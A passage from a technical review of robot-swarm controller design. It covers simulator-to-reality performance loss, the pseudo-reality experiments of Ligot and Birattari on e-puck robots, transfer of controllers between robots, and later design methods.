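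Model A was the laboratory's usual simulator and model B the pseudo-reality. The two differ only in noise. Model B has three times as much noise on the wheels, 18 times as much on the light sensors and a slightly higher chance that a robot fails to locate a neighbour. Ligot and Birattari found these settings by trial and error while looking for a model that would reproduce an earlier result, in which EvoStick beat Vanilla in simulation but lost to it on real robots. Such a change of order is called a rank inversion. Because they chose model B to produce a rank inversion, the inversion it produced is not evidence of anything by itself.

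Ligot and Birattari designed controllers on each of two models, A and B, and scored them on both. If performance fell only because the test model was more complex than the design model, it could fall from A to B or from B to A, but not both. They report that it fell even when they could rule out that the test model was more complex. They got the same result after replacing model B with many models drawn at random from a range of noise levels around model A. A controller can therefore lose performance simply because the test conditions differ from the design conditions. These experiments do not show how much of the loss on real robots arises in this way.

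In their 2022 paper, Ligot and Birattari examined whether a pseudo-reality can predict results on real robots. They collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 tasks. All the controllers had been designed on model A and tested on real e-pucks. They rescored each one on model A, on model B and on randomly drawn models, then compared these scores with the real ones. In the table, the typical error is the median difference between predicted and real scores as a percentage of the real score, calculated by taking the square root of the paper's squared errors. "Family" means neural networks, ready-made behaviours or human designs.

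| Simulator used to predict | Typical error, neural networks | Typical error, ready-made behaviours | Pairs in the right order, same family | Pairs in the right order, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (used for design) | About 510% | 32% | 45% | 51% |
| Model B | 100% | 30% | 46% | 67% |
| One randomly drawn model | 126% | 32% | 45% | 60% |

The simulator used for design typically predicted about six times the score that a neural network achieved on the robots. Model B's predictions were much better, but their typical error was still as large as the real score. For controllers built from ready-made behaviours, all three predictions were about equally good, as expected if those controllers had not overfitted. Model A's predictions for human designs were typically off by 28%, and some of the designers had been free to write any code. This suggests that a controller doesn't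 need a restricted design to be predictable, provided that no automatic search has fitted it to the simulator.

Pseudo-reality was much less useful for choosing between two controllers. When both came from the same family, none of the simulators predicted the better one more accurately than chance. Model B correctly predicted the better controller in 67% of pairs from different families, but always predicting that the neural network would do worse might be just as accurate. Taking the median of 30 or 50 randomly drawn models improved the predictions slightly, and using 500 gave no further improvement. Pseudo-reality can therefore help identify types of controller that are likely to fail on the robot, but it is a poor way to choose the best controller of a given type. All of this evidence comes from one model of robot and one design simulator.

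Since model B predicted the robots better, it might seem the better place to design controllers. Ligot and Birattari tested this with EvoStick and Chocolate on two tasks, making ten runs for each combination of method, task and model. They tested all 80 controllers on 20 e-pucks and calculated the average loss as a share of the simulated score:

| Method | Loss after design on model A | Loss after design on model B |
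|---|---|---|
| EvoStick | 81% | 86% |
| Chocolate | 29% | 25% |

Designing controllers on model B brought no improvement. Model B had been the better predictor only while no search had optimised controllers in it. Once EvoStick had done so, model B overstated the robots' performance as badly as model A did. This is strong evidence that EvoStick's losses are not due to a particular fault in model A.

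The experiment is also the closest these swarm studies come to testing varied noise as a remedy, since model B was much noisier. The extra noise did not help EvoStick. However, both models applied noise of a fixed strength at every time step, whereas Jakobi recommends changing the noise level between trials.

Ligot and Birattari suggest using predictors of this kind to decide when to stop a search, which would solve the main problem with early stopping. But the results for model B suggest that if the search checks the pseudo-reality too often, it will in effect optimise for that model too, and the check will become less reliable. Drawing a new model for each check would be safer.

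### A second robot and later comparisons

In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023), Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues repeated the comparison of EvoStick and Chocolate with a second robot, the Mercator, which is about three times the size of an e-puck. They designed 120 controllers for three tasks, ten for each combination of method, robot and task, and tested them on swarms of three robots. Chocolate's controllers behaved satisfactorily on both physical robots, while EvoStick's typically failed to reproduce their simulated results on either. Three robots cannot crowd as 20 can, so crowding is probably not the only reason EvoStick's controllers failed.

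The researchers also tested controllers designed for one robot on the other. In simulation, EvoStick's controllers did better than Chocolate's on the robot they were designed for but worse on the other, another rank inversion, this time between two simulated robots. EvoStick's e-pucks outperformed its Mercators in simulation, but the Mercators did better in the physical tests, even though the laboratory had developed EvoStick for e-pucks. The size of the reality gap therefore depends on the robot as well as the method.

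The practical advice for someone changing robots is to rerun the design method for the new robot instead of reusing the old controller. The journal version, *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* (2024), reaches the same conclusion.

Later work has mostly extended methods that assemble ready-made parts. *AutoMoDe-Mate* introduced a method specialised in spreading robots out in space. In tests with 20 e-pucks on three tasks of that kind, it outperformed both neural-network methods and other methods that use ready-made parts. Its advantage over general-purpose methods is unsurprising, since it was built for such tasks. *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* studies robots that coordinate through marks left in their surroundings. Its neural-network baseline is an adaptation of EvoStick with 427 weights, over eight times as many as the original.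 If overfitting is the main problem, a network with fewer weights or a shorter search would be a stronger baseline. Hasselmann and colleagues consider techniques that limit overfitting the most promising direction for neural networks.

*Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) trained controllers to imitate demonstrations, some made by people and some by controllers that had learned in simulation. On real TurtleBot 4 robots, all but one of the controllers produced recognisable versions of the intended behaviour. The robots had built-in collision protection that the simulator lacked, so they slowed down and turned away from each other earlier than in simulation. This raised some scores and lowered others, and in one task the real robots scored better than the simulated ones. This mix of gains and losses looks more like ordinary imprecision than exploitation of simulator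 errors.

Some new comparisons still use no physical robots. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) tested its swarm controllers only in simulation, citing the cost of physical trials, the risk of damage and the difficulty of repeating conditions exactly. It ran 100 trials to measure how the controllers handled new situations, including rebuilt environments. These trials help show whether the controllers depend on one layout, but every layout in the same simulator shares the same errors in friction and sensing. Retesting the controllers with different simulated physics and noise would require only computing time and could reveal severe overfitting before any physical trials.
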